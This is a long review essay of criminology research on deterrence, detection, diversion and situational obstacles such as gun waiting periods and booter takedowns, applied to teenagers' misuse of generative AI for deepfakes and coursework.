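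The result is hard to reconcile with the view that teenagers never look ahead. Some may plan further ahead than the developmental account suggests, or older gang members may recruit more juveniles when the law treats juveniles mildly. Either way, the effect seems to depend on the kind of crime. Arrests for drink-driving and breaches of alcohol laws, which have little to do with gangs or criminal careers, didn't rise in any age group under 18.

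The largest estimate comes from adults whom Italy pardoned in 2006. In the first seven months, each 10% increase in the sentence a person would face for a new crime was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Roodman thinks deterrence is the most likely explanation, but suspects that the threat had unusual force because it was personal. The state had released these people early and told them what would happen if they reoffended, whereas a new law addressed to everyone doesn't have the same force.

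### What happens after the punishment

Other researchers have followed young people who had already been through the courts. Their results concern specific deterrence and incapacitation, and some initially seem to support harsher penalties.

Mueller-Smith, Pyle and Walker (2022), in *Estimating the Impact of the Age of Criminal Majority*, studied first-time felony defendants in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit. The county then prosecuted people as adults from age 17, so they compared defendants accused of crimes just before and just after that birthday. Those prosecuted as adults had 0.48 fewer felony cases over the next five years (20% fewer), but they also earned $674 less a year (21% less). The number of first offences did not drop meaningfully at 17, so the threat of adult prosecution seems to have deterred few people.

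The researchers then tried to find out which part of adult prosecution made the difference. They used machine learning to predict the outcome each defendant would have received in either court, and compared people with similar predictions. Prison reduced later crime by keeping people confined, but an adult conviction made later trouble with the law more likely. Among defendants whose cases were dismissed, those who had been through adult court reoffended less than those who had been through juvenile court, which was the evidence for specific deterrence. If that result is right, the scare of adult prosecution can reduce reoffending when no conviction follows.

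Massachusetts moved most 17-year-olds from adult to juvenile court in September 2013. Loeffler and Braga (2022), in *Estimating the effects of shrinking the criminal justice system on criminal recidivism*, examined 29,836 cases from the two years on either side of the change, with 18-year-olds as the comparison group. They measured reoffending by whether the person appeared in court on a new charge, and found that it increased among the 17-year-olds, especially those with no earlier record.

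Loeffler and Braga suggest that the result for first offenders may reflect weaker deterrence, but also that it may arise because juvenile courts put more teenagers under supervision before trial. Close to a third of felony cases in American state courts end in dismissal or acquittal, and the share is probably much higher for older teenagers. A 17-year-old with a clean record may therefore be treated more leniently in adult court than in juvenile court, even though juvenile court is meant to help him. Closer supervision could also mean that officials notice more of what he does, so the result does not establish that first offenders need a tougher court.

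For minor offences, whether adolescents go to juvenile or adult court may have little effect on reoffending. In 2010, Illinois raised the juvenile court age limit for misdemeanours, the less serious class of crimes. Loeffler and Grunwald (2015), in *Decriminalizing Delinquency*, analysed 22,779 misdemeanour arrests in Chicago and found little evidence that the change affected whether 17-year-olds were arrested again within two years.

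The Pathways to Desistance study, from which Loughran and colleagues drew their findings, compared types of punishment more directly. It followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court had found them guilty, mostly of felonies. Those sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests and 10.9 self-reported offences a year, compared with 0.63 arrests and 8.3 offences for those on probation. Taken at face value, these differences would mean that custody makes teenagers offend more.

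But judges send the riskiest offenders to institutions. Among young people matched on background and history, the gap almost disappeared, both in arrests and in self-reported offending. This suggests that custody neither reduced nor increased reoffending on average, though matching can only account for known characteristics. Longer stays did not reduce reoffending more than shorter ones, although there were too few very short stays to say much about those.

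"Scared Straight" programmes try to deter teenagers from crime by taking them to a prison, where inmates describe life inside, often in brutal terms. In a 2013 review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that pools research on social policy, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues found nine American trials that had randomly assigned young people to a visit or to no visit. In the seven trials whose reoffending figures could be combined, the odds of a new offence were about 70% higher among the teenagers who went. If 40% would otherwise have reoffended, that would raise the figure to about 53%.

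The trials were small and date from 1967 to 1992, so the size of the harm is uncertain. They are still strong evidence against vivid warnings about prison, because random assignment avoids the problem with the raw Pathways comparison. Nobody knows exactly why the visits backfired, but some boys may have admired the inmates or taken the visit as a dare.

The Danish reform also seems to have increased reoffending among those it caught. Of the 14-year-olds who offended under the old rules, 36% had reoffended within 18 months, compared with 41% under the new ones. The difference was about four percentage points after Damm and colleagues adjusted for background, though the second group came from slightly more troubled families and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. One explanation is labelling, in which a teenager with a record comes to see himself as a criminal and others treat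 him as one. Another is that the punishment was milder than he had expected.

Damm and colleagues also cite a review of 29 trials and similar studies, in which formal processing by the juvenile justice system led to more delinquency than sending young people to a programme or doing nothing. This may help explain why the results from Denmark and Massachusetts differ. Denmark replaced social workers with courts, while Massachusetts replaced adult courts with juvenile courts that may have intervened more. The amount of official involvement could matter more than how harsh the law is on paper, but no study here tests that directly.

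### Does this apply to a first-time offender with a phone?

Every teenager in the Florida sample had been arrested before. Lee and McCrary chose them partly because many other teenagers would never commit a serious crime, and so couldn't be deterred from one. A boy who makes one fake nude of a classmate may have a clean record and more to lose, which could make him more responsive to the threat of punishment. But there was little sign of this elsewhere. First offences in Detroit didn't fall noticeably when adult law began to apply, and the Danish reform didn't reduce crime among 14-year-olds with no earlier offences.

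A more important limit is that these studies compare different levels of punishment. A 17-year-old in Florida already knew that burglary was illegal and that police might arrest him for it. But a first law or a clear school rule could change what teenagers think is wrong, as well as what they fear, if they currently think deepfake nudes are legal. The evidence casts doubt on whether raising a maximum sentence from one year to three would achieve much, but it doesn't justify leaving sexual deepfakes unpunished.

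In other ways, the severity of the penalty should matter even less for deepfakes than for street crime. Lee and McCrary estimated that about 8% of serious crimes lead to an arrest, because victims report 42% of them and police make an arrest in about 20% of the cases they know of. Someone who makes a fake nude and never shows it to anyone has almost no chance of being arrested, so a heavier sentence would add almost nothing to the expected penalty.

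Planned misuse may be different, because an amateur hacker gets better with practice and can find buyers for what he steals, much like the gang members in Arora's theory. Harsher penalties might persuade some of these teenagers to stop before they become skilled, but nobody in this literature has tested that. The evidence applies even less to dishonest coursework, because schools punish it with failing marks and suspensions, and these studies are all about courts.

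Longer sentences would probably do little to deter the typical teenager who makes a sexual deepfake. Even at Lee and McCrary's upper limit, doubling the sentence would reduce offending by about 9%. If the Detroit results carry over, a conviction could also lower his earnings for years and make him more likely to reoffend.

The more promising results, from the dismissed cases in Detroit and the Italian pardon, involved people the authorities had already caught, who had good reason to believe the next threat applied to them. A head teacher who tells a boy exactly what will happen if he makes another image may have a similar effect, but that warning can only come after he has made the first one and somebody has found out.

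## Does a higher chance of being caught deter adolescents?

In a review of research on punishment and crime, Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishment deters strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. Loughran and colleagues point out, however, that most deterrence research has studied adults. A higher chance of being caught can deter a teenager only if he notices the increase and acts on it.

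People often fail to notice when their chance of being caught rises. According to *Arrested Development*, several studies have compared the actual risk of punishment with what people believe it to be, and none found a relationship. Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues (2024), in *Using Risk of Crime Detection to Study Change*, describe a more encouraging experiment in the Netherlands, where police stopped moped riders more often during certain periods and this affected how likely riders thought punishment was. But a boy using a nudify service has nothing like a visible checkpoint to show him whether anyone is watching.

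### Who took part in the Pathways study

Much of what is known about how young offenders judge their risk of being caught comes from Pathways to Desistance, which also compared custody with probation. Between November 2000 and March 2003, its researchers enrolled 700 young people in Philadelphia and 654 in the Phoenix area. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* reports that the initial participation rate was 67% and that between 84% and 93% of those who joined took part in each later round. Participants were 16 on average, 84% were male, and about three quarters had been brought to court before.

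Each participant had a four-hour interview, then further interviews every six months for three years and once a year for four more. The interviewers asked participants which crimes they had committed and how likely they thought they were to get caught, and the researchers also collected court and arrest records. The researchers could therefore compare a person's beliefs before and after an arrest, which a single survey doesn't allow.

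The participants were serious offenders, and the interviews ended in 2010, long before anyone could make a fake nude in seconds. The results are more useful for understanding how young people learn about risk than for predicting how a boy with a clean record would behave.

### How an arrest changes the estimate

In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) treated each offence as evidence about the risk of being caught. In Bayesian learning, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The adjustments get smaller as the evidence behind the belief accumulates.

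Suppose, in an invented example, a boy thinks he would get caught one time in ten, and believes this as firmly as if he had seen 20 offences, two of which ended in arrest. If he offends again and gets away with it, his estimate falls to 2 in 21, or 9.5%. If police arrest him, it rises to 3 in 21, or 14.3%. For a more experienced boy, whose 10% estimate is based on 200 offences, an arrest would raise it only to 10.4%.

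The Pathways participants raised their estimates of the risk of arrest after being arrested and lowered them after offending undetected. Anwar and Loughran found that someone who committed one crime and was arrested for it estimated his risk as 6.3% higher than if he had escaped arrest. Loughran and colleagues, summarising the same work, give the increase as about 5%. The size of the increase depended on the ratio of arrests to crimes, so one arrest among ten offences raised the estimate only about a tenth as much as an arrest for a single offence. Experienced offenders responded least to an arrest. Loughran and colleagues conclude that arrests change perceptions most when they come early, before a young person has built up a long record of undetected offences.

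Even the larger figure is modest. If it is in percentage points, a boy who put his risk of being caught at 10% would put it at about 16% after an arrest. If it is a proportion of his earlier estimate, that estimate would barely change. Barnes and colleagues found a similarly small change among 985 New Zealanders interviewed at ages 18, 21, 26 and 38. A new conviction was associated with an estimate about three percentage points higher, a difference that narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

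Young people also learn from what happens to others. *Modeling Change in Perceptions about Sanction Threats*, which surveyed a panel of 1,530 American high-school students, found that how much a student's friends offended was one of the strongest influences on how the student's estimate of the chance of being caught changed. A boy whose friends have all used a nudify service without getting into trouble may conclude that it is safe before trying it himself.

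It is less clear whether an arrest for one crime makes other crimes look riskier. Loughran and colleagues report that it affects only crimes of the same broad type, such as stealing or violence. But the abstract of Anwar and Loughran's paper describes a partial spillover, in which people arrested for an aggressive crime also raised their estimates of the risk of being caught for crimes that bring in money. In the New Zealand data, people who thought one crime risky tended to think others risky too, which suggests a general sense of risk. These findings are compatible, because someone who sees all crimes as risky can still raise one estimate more than the others after an arrest. If being caught mostly changes how risky similar acts look, catching students who submit AI-written essays would do little to deter them from making deepfakes.

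### A possible threshold at 30%

In the simple model, a rise in perceived risk from 5% to 15% deters as much as a rise from 45% to 55%. *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory* (2011) tested this with data from the Pathways study, plotting perceived risk against self-reported offending without assuming the shape of the curve.

Among people who put their risk of being caught below about 30%, those with higher estimates were no less likely to offend. From there to about 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell much faster. The researchers could only place the lower threshold between 30% and 40%. Earlier studies had found similar thresholds, but not in data on individuals.

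One explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people simplify a risky choice before they weigh it and may ignore very unlikely outcomes. This would explain why someone ignores a 2% chance of arrest, but it explains less well why he would ignore a 25% chance, which few people would call very unlikely. Loughran and colleagues suggest instead that offenders don't find the threat credible until they think the authorities catch people fairly often.

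The threshold appears in a correlation between perceived risk and behaviour, and the 2011 paper warns against interpreting the slope of the curve as cause and effect. Nobody raised one group's perceived risk from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 50%, then compared how the groups behaved.

Whether the threshold matters for a particular act depends on how likely people initially think they are to be caught, and many young people's estimates are high. Barnes and colleagues report how often people expected to be caught if they committed a crime on ten different days. At 18, the average answer was 52% for shoplifting, 64% for burglary and 71% for car theft. The average for using marijuana was 12% at 21, the age at which interviewers first asked about it.

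Using marijuana is probably the closest of these to making a fake nude that never leaves the maker's phone, because both are private acts that give nobody an obvious reason to call the police. Sending the image to a group chat is more like shoplifting, because someone may recognise the victim and tell her. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that makers could estimate their risk of being caught as below the threshold when they create an image and above it when they think about sharing it.

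The answers for theft and burglary look far too high. Lee and McCrary estimated that only about 8% of serious crimes in the United States lead to an arrest. Tyler argues that deterrence relies heavily on ordinary people overestimating their risk, so telling teenagers the true odds could weaken it. The effect of publicity can also wear off. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offending only until people realised that the actual risk was still low.

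The New Zealand study suggests that 18-year-olds offend more than 38-year-olds mainly for reasons other than underestimating their chances of getting caught, since average perceived risk rose by only about four percentage points between those ages. *Cognitive loopholes of crime* (Decrop, McManamon and colleagues, 2025) did find that perceived punishment rose and perceived rewards fell as 1,170 male Pathways participants grew up, but both changes slowed over time.

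### When the risk is uncertain

Two people may both put their risk of being caught at 20%, although one is sure of the figure and the other thinks it could be anything from zero to 40%. Experiments on gambling show that most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when the average is the same. If offenders feel the same way about punishment, they should be deterred more when the risk is uncertain.

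In *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011) tested whether uncertainty about the risk of being caught adds to deterrence, using hypothetical choices put to college students and the Pathways data. When perceived risk was low, uncertainty added to deterrence for some crimes, which in the Pathways data were those that bring in money. When perceived risk was high, uncertainty reduced deterrence.

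This is slightly puzzling, because if people ignore any risk below 30%, it shouldn't matter how sure they are that it is 20%. Perhaps someone takes the risk seriously because they think it might be as high as 40%, but neither paper establishes this. The practical suggestion for police is to vary unpredictably where and when they patrol, which needn't cost more. An AI company could similarly choose not to disclose which requests its staff review. On this evidence, that might deter a teenager who plans to sell stolen phone lines, but we have no particular reason to expect it to deter someone making a fake nude for fun.

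### Does low perceived risk cause offending, or the other way round?

Many early studies used a single survey to ask people how likely they thought they were to get caught and which crimes they had committed. Those who saw less risk had usually offended more. Researchers took this as evidence of deterrence, but the crimes came before the survey. People who had shoplifted ten times without getting caught had good reason to think the risk was low, so their offending could have shaped their beliefs. Criminologists call this the experiential effect.

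Researchers can reduce the problem with a panel study, which measures beliefs in a first interview and later behaviour in a second. Paternoster and Iovanni did this in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity* (1986), with 1,173 students at nine high schools in a city in the south-eastern United States. In autumn 1981, the students estimated how likely the police would be to catch them for petty theft, vandalism, underage drinking and marijuana use, and how much of a problem the punishment would be. A year later, they reported how often they had done each since the first interview.

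Perceived severity had a correlation of -0.27 with past offending but only -0.19 with later offending, so some of the apparent deterrence came from past offending changing students' perceptions. The correlation for perceived certainty weakened less, from -0.31 to -0.27. Measuring perceptions before the offending doesn't fully solve the problem, because students who had offended before tended to offend again (the correlation was 0.67). A boy who had learned by 15 that nobody gets caught would give a low estimate of the risk in the first survey and report more offences in the second, even if the estimate had no influence on him.

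Other differences between students could also produce the correlation. A girl with strict parents might both expect to get caught and have fewer chances to drink. Paternoster and Iovanni therefore held constant students' parental supervision, moral beliefs, friends' behaviour and several other factors. The standardised effect of perceived certainty then shrank from -0.24 to -0.01. Paternoster likewise found, in a review of studies from 1972 to 1986 titled *The deterrent effect of the perceived certainty and severity of punishment*, that the moderate effects of both certainty and severity disappeared in panel studies whose models included more variables.

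Later evidence supports deterrence more strongly. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the New Zealand data in which people who perceived a higher risk at 18 reported less crime at 26, even after the researchers allowed for self-control and social background. *Rational Choice and Developmental Influences on Recidivism Among Adolescent Felony Offenders* found less crime over two years among young offenders when the risks and consequences of punishment were prominent in their minds, though the effect varied with maturity and mental health. Perceived risk probably influences offending, but not by much. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

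### Parents and friends matter more than police

In Paternoster and Iovanni's full model, the strongest predictor of later offending was how much a student's friends offended (standardised effect 0.30). Moral beliefs (-0.17) and parental supervision (-0.15) came next, followed by the disapproval a student expected from other people (-0.09). The legal penalty had no clear effect. Students who thought punishment would be a big problem seem to have been thinking largely of the social disapproval and damage to schooling they expected. Once the researchers allowed for these, the correlation between perceived severity and later offending shrank from -0.19 to -0.05.

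School mattered less than home and friends. Neither attachment to school nor fear of educational consequences had a clear effect of its own in the full model. The result for friends should be treated with some caution, since teenagers who already want to drink or steal may choose friends who do the same.

Paternoster and Iovanni also mention a survey that asked British youths what the most important consequence of an arrest would be. In it, 68% chose trouble with family or friends, 22% chose the chance of losing their job, and 10% chose the punishment itself. This fits the earlier suggestion that shame is a large part of what makes being caught unpleasant for a teenager.

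The near-zero effect of a higher chance of being caught may be misleading. If a boy fears the police mainly because they would call his mother, a statistical model that holds family and social pressure constant removes much of the police's deterrent effect. Paternoster and Iovanni accept that legal punishment may work by setting off informal reactions. They also stress that they studied only minor offences, and that deterrence may work differently for more serious and calculated crimes.

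For deepfakes, what matters may therefore be how likely an adolescent thinks it is that a parent or a respected friend will find out, which can happen without an arrest. But friends can also encourage misuse, and a boy whose friends would laugh at the image has much less to fear from them finding out than one whose friends would be disgusted.

### What should happen once a teenager is caught?

When adults catch more teenagers, the way they respond can undo some of the benefit. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, pooled the 29 trials that Damm and colleagues mention. The trials covered 7,304 juveniles who had come to official attention, mostly for less serious offences. Researchers randomly assigned some to go through the juvenile justice system as usual and diverted the others. About half the trials offered the diverted group a service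 such as family counselling, and the rest released them without one.

Formal processing did not reduce offending on any of the overall measures. At the first follow-up, it increased the share who offended again by about 5 to 6%, although the margin of error just included no effect. At the longest follow-up, the difference was larger and harder to attribute to chance. Most of the harm appeared when formal processing was compared with diversion to a service, and it made almost no difference to the share who reoffended when compared with simple release. About three quarters of the trials predate 1990, so they may not describe today's courts well.

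In *Crossroads in juvenile justice*, Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues (2020) followed 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 for five years after a first arrest in California, Louisiana or Philadelphia. 547 of them went before a judge. The other 669 stayed out of court and typically had one to six months of supervision, with tasks such as writing an apology, attending classes or doing community service. To make the two groups comparable, the researchers chose offences, such as theft and simple assault, for which prosecutors and courts had formally processed between 35% and 65% of first offenders in earlier years.

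The boys who went to court were more likely to be arrested again and to spend time in custody. They were also more violent, had more delinquent friends and were less likely to finish high school. These differences did not depend on age, race or ethnicity. Nobody assigned the boys at random, so officials may have sent the more troubled ones to court for reasons that the statistical adjustments missed. But the randomised trials found effects in the same direction.

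Labelling is one possible explanation for the Danish result, and it may apply here too. A boy whom a court has declared delinquent may lose opportunities at school or work, and the police may watch him more closely and arrest him for things they would once have overlooked. If so, some of the extra arrests would reflect closer attention rather than more crime. The five trials that asked young people about their own offending could have shown whether offending itself rose, but their combined result was too imprecise. Another explanation is that courts and their programmes bring boys into contact with more delinquent peers.

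All the young people in these comparisons had already been caught, so the results can't show whether catching them helped. *A Large Specific Deterrent Effect of Arrest for Patronizing a Prostitute* summarises earlier research suggesting that arresting young offenders, rather than not detecting them, may do nothing to reduce later offending and may slightly increase it. The paper itself found a large deterrent effect, but in a very different group. Differences in how much people have to lose could explain some of the contrast. Loughran and colleagues cite a Milwaukee study of domestic violence in which arrest deterred men who were married and employed but made further violence more likely among those who were neither.

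Many first-time deepfake makers also have a lot to lose, which gives some reason to think that catching them would deter them, and some reason to be cautious about sending them to court. A school could require an apology, remove the images and involve the parents without giving the boy a criminal record. However, the trials measured only reoffending, and a victim may reasonably want more than an apology.

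### If deepfake makers think they are safe

None of these studies covered generative models, so it is unknown whether AI misuse has a threshold or where it would lie. If the Pathways threshold applies and most users put their risk of being caught well below 30%, a modest increase in detection may have no effect. Even an arrest might not be enough, since it would raise a boy's estimate of his risk from 10% to only about 16%.

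A threshold would also make friction less effective. If the boy in the earlier example treats a 2% risk as zero, an obstacle has to be worth 10 rather than 4 to stop him.

Tyler proposes to address the threshold by concentrating enforcement on particular people and places, so that the risk there becomes high enough to deter. A school can't monitor what every pupil does at home, but it could follow up every report of an image in a class group chat, promptly and in a way that other pupils notice. That might make sharing feel risky even if making an image still felt safe. The school would have to do this without identifying the victim, which is difficult when the whole year group has seen the picture.

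The timing of detection matters because generative models let users quickly build up experience of not being caught. An adolescent could make 20 images in an evening without being caught, and the Pathways results suggest that each one would make him feel a little safer. If a parent notices the first image, the adolescent may conclude that people who do this get caught, but if the school finds out three months later, he may think he was unlucky once.

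## Do small obstacles prevent impulsive acts or only postpone them?

A school can only respond to a deepfake that somebody reports, whereas an obstacle can work even if nobody finds out. Criminologists have studied obstacles since about 1980 as situational crime prevention, an approach associated with Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish. It changes the setting in which a person decides whether to offend, rather than the person. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, add that a situational measure has to act immediately before the crime. A refusal or a payment page meets that condition, unlike a school assembly.

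The long-standing objection to obstacles is displacement. A thief who can't break into one car may try the next, or come back the next day with better tools. If every thwarted offender did this, obstacles would only change where or when crimes happen.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that made it possible to look for displacement. Across 574 separate checks, it found signs of displacement in 26% and the opposite in 27%, a fall in crime that the measure hadn't directly targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, for example, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which collects research for police forces,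 suggests that offenders often know about new measures but not how far they extend, so they avoid more targets than they need to.

The 26% is only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and about half of the 200 or more evaluations they started with did not examine displacement at all. Still, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, also concluded that displacement was not common.

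These figures may not carry over to the internet, because it is easier to switch websites than to start burgling in another town, which requires travelling there and learning its streets.

### Waiting for a handgun

Many American states have made handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive their guns, in the hope that any anger or despair will pass.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covered every change in handgun waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state, with a margin of error from about 5% to 28%. Homicides by other means didn't change noticeably, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

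The yearly totals also suggest that waits prevent some killings rather than only postponing them. Gun homicides were still about 17% lower four or more years after a state adopted its law. If a wait only delayed killings by a few days, nearly all of them would still happen in the same year and the total would hardly change.

Luca and colleagues then looked at a change that states hadn't chosen. From 1994 to 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait, which was new in 19 states. The estimated fall was again 17%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the longer analysis includes the same years and because the Act also required background checks. If the analysis doesn't adjust for those checks, the estimated fall shrinks to about 10% and could be due to chance.

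Other researchers have not found the effect on homicide. Rohan (2018) reports a study by the economist Griffin Edwards and colleagues that found purchase delays prevented suicides but not homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that waiting periods lower gun homicides by 1% from the fifth year onward, with a plausible range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, however, rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides as moderate. The 17% estimate is therefore at the optimistic end, and the true effect could be close to zero.

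### Delay and suicide

The most careful measurements of whether a short delay can outlast a short crisis come from research on suicide, which has little in common with a prank or a fake nude. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) note in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* that periods of elevated suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average, so a wait of several days would cover most of them.

The effects on firearm suicides are small but fairly consistent. Edwards and colleagues estimate a reduction of 2 to 5%, and Donohue and colleagues, using county records from 1987 to 2019, estimate 3.3%. When Donohue and colleagues applied the older statistical method to similar data, they got 7%, because that method sometimes compares states that change their laws later with states that have already changed theirs. Luca and colleagues used the older method for both homicides and suicides, which is another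 reason to be cautious about their 17% estimate.

Donohue and colleagues found no sign that people turned to other means of suicide. Luca and colleagues got mixed results. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in their main analysis, but when they controlled for each state's long-term trend and for economic and demographic changes, the fall disappeared and suicides by other means rose.

Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, found that firearm suicides fell by about 5% and all suicides by about 2% under waiting periods. Firearms accounted for 53% of American suicides in 2020, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. If no one switched to another method, a 5% fall in firearm suicides would lower the total by about 2.7%. The observed fall of about 2% is not far below that, which suggests that most of the people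 whom the delay stopped did not die by other means.

The study's geographic finding is more useful for judging obstacles in general. Counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period had no statistically significant reduction in suicides, and counties further away accounted for the overall fall. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary by an American data archive, attributes this to easier access to guns across the border. Border counties may also differ in other ways, but the earlier model predicts this pattern when a substitute is nearby.

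If delays work by interrupting impulses, they should help young people most. Donohue and colleagues found that firearm suicides fell by 6.1% at ages 21 to 34. In older groups, the falls were under 3% and could be due to chance. But Hadah, in a 2026 study, reports a fall of 12% overall and 40% among people over 55. The two studies can't both be right about age, and nothing yet explains the difference.

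A separate study of gun laws from 1991 to 2020 included people under 21. Public Health Post's *A Law for Life* reports the study's estimate that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun reduce firearm suicides among young adults by 39%, compared with 12% for minimum-age laws. According to the Global Neurology Academy, permit laws also lowered the overall suicide rate by 14%, while age laws made no significant difference to it. But besides delaying the purchase, a permit law requires the buyer to apply in person and involves the police, so it has the same ambiguity as a paywall, and the 39% can't be credited to waiting alone.

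### Cyberattacks for hire

Booters are a closer comparison for AI misuse than handgun sales, where the buyers are adults in a shop. A booter is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for paying customers, flooding a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need no skill. They use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Police believe most users are minors. Many users wrongly think the attacks are legal, just as some teenagers think deepfake nudes are legal.

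In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used a network of decoy servers to count attacks each week. They modelled the expected number from the long-term trend and the season, since attacks rise in the school holidays, and looked for periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when the count fell well below it. Five of these dips matched events that had disrupted the booter market.

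| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing of a man involved with the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Closure of one large booter, Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of the booter section of HackForums, a hacking forum (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 booter web addresses, with three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

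Collier and colleagues conclude that sentences had no consistent effect. The Mirai figure is large, but other events were disrupting the market at the time, and the fall varied widely between countries. The suspended sentence in the vDOS case matches one of the five dips, but a 24-month sentence for a 19-year-old who ran another booter, Titaniumstresser, doesn't match any. With only two cases, this is weak evidence against the idea that harsher sentences deter more.

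The closure on HackForums is the closest example in the table to pure friction. It punished nobody and left the booters running, but customers lost the place where they found and compared them. Its effect lasted the longest of the five. Some users moved to a replacement forum, which never had more than about 800 members. However, police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier, which may explain some of the effect.

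Closing a single booter did less. Webstresser was the biggest at the time, but attacks returned to normal within weeks of its closure, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. The FBI's wider operation reduced attacks for longer, although *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the same seizures, found a smaller drop. Collier and colleagues looked for dips first and matched them to events afterwards, which weakens all these estimates. They acknowledge that something else could have caused some of the falls.

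### Advertisements that warned searchers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements told them that the attacks were illegal, and cost a few thousand pounds. In the first month, Google displayed them about 12,700 times, and 517 people clicked.

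Attacks on British targets had been rising through 2017, though more slowly than attacks on American ones. During the campaign, the British trend flattened while the American one steepened. The pause lasted seven or eight months, ending a few months after the advertisements stopped. Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains the pause. They think the advertisements kept newcomers out by undermining a common belief among booter users that the attacks are harmless and practically legal.

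This is a comparison of two countries over one period, and it has not held up well. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, with six similar countries for comparison, and found mixed effects that gave no clear sign of a reduction. Their test may have missed something, because many attacks come from abroad. In records from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands, and advertisements shown to Dutch users couldn't affect the rest. Even so, the British result now looks like the best case rather than the typical one. (An advertisement reaches people who are still searching, and a warning inside a service may work differently.)

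### When the closed services came back

In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the sites and their visitors afterwards. Twenty-five of the booters returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Most had changed only the ending of the address, yet the new sites drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Having to find a slightly different address seems to have been enough to stop most customers from returning, at least to that site.

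The seizures cut attacks by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. When police seized more addresses in May 2023, all 11 booters came back and the number of attacks barely changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the customers, or that users found other methods.

Police had redirected the seized web addresses to a warning page, which let the researchers see who visited. About a quarter of visitors, counted by IP address, tried more than one seized site, so they evidently knew of alternatives. The rest may have given up or gone straight to a booter that police had missed.

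It is also unclear whether payment obstacles prevent attacks. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The extra payment step apparently drove the rest away from vDOS, but nobody knows how many of them bought attacks elsewhere.

The recovery also doesn't prove that the original users came back, because the counts record attacks, not people. If one 15-year-old lost interest during the six quiet weeks and another discovered booters in February, the total would return to its old level even though the obstacle had stopped the first permanently. The handgun studies can better separate prevention from postponement because the laws stayed in force and deaths stayed lower year after year, whereas the takedown was an obstacle for only six weeks.

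### Does AI misuse meet the same conditions?

Obstacles worked best when the urge was likely to fade before the obstacle lifted and no equal substitute was close by. Some AI misuse meets the first condition. A boy who wonders what a classmate would look like naked, or a girl who wants to frighten her parents with a picture of an intruder, may have forgotten the idea by the next day. But revenge on a bully is likely to stay tempting for as long as the bullying continues.

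However, a handgun buyer waits for days, while a refusal or a warning delays a user for seconds. None of these studies tested a delay that short. They are better evidence for a waiting period for new accounts on an image generator than for an extra click.

Coursework is different, because the temptation to have a chatbot write an essay grows as the deadline approaches. A delay could still prevent this if it lasted past the deadline, even if the student remained tempted. Luca and colleagues suggest that a waiting period can work by delaying a gun purchase until the gun would no longer be of use. Similarly, an essay that arrived a day late would be useless to a student who started the night before. But a chatbot company could hardly impose a one-day delay on everyone else who wants help with writing.

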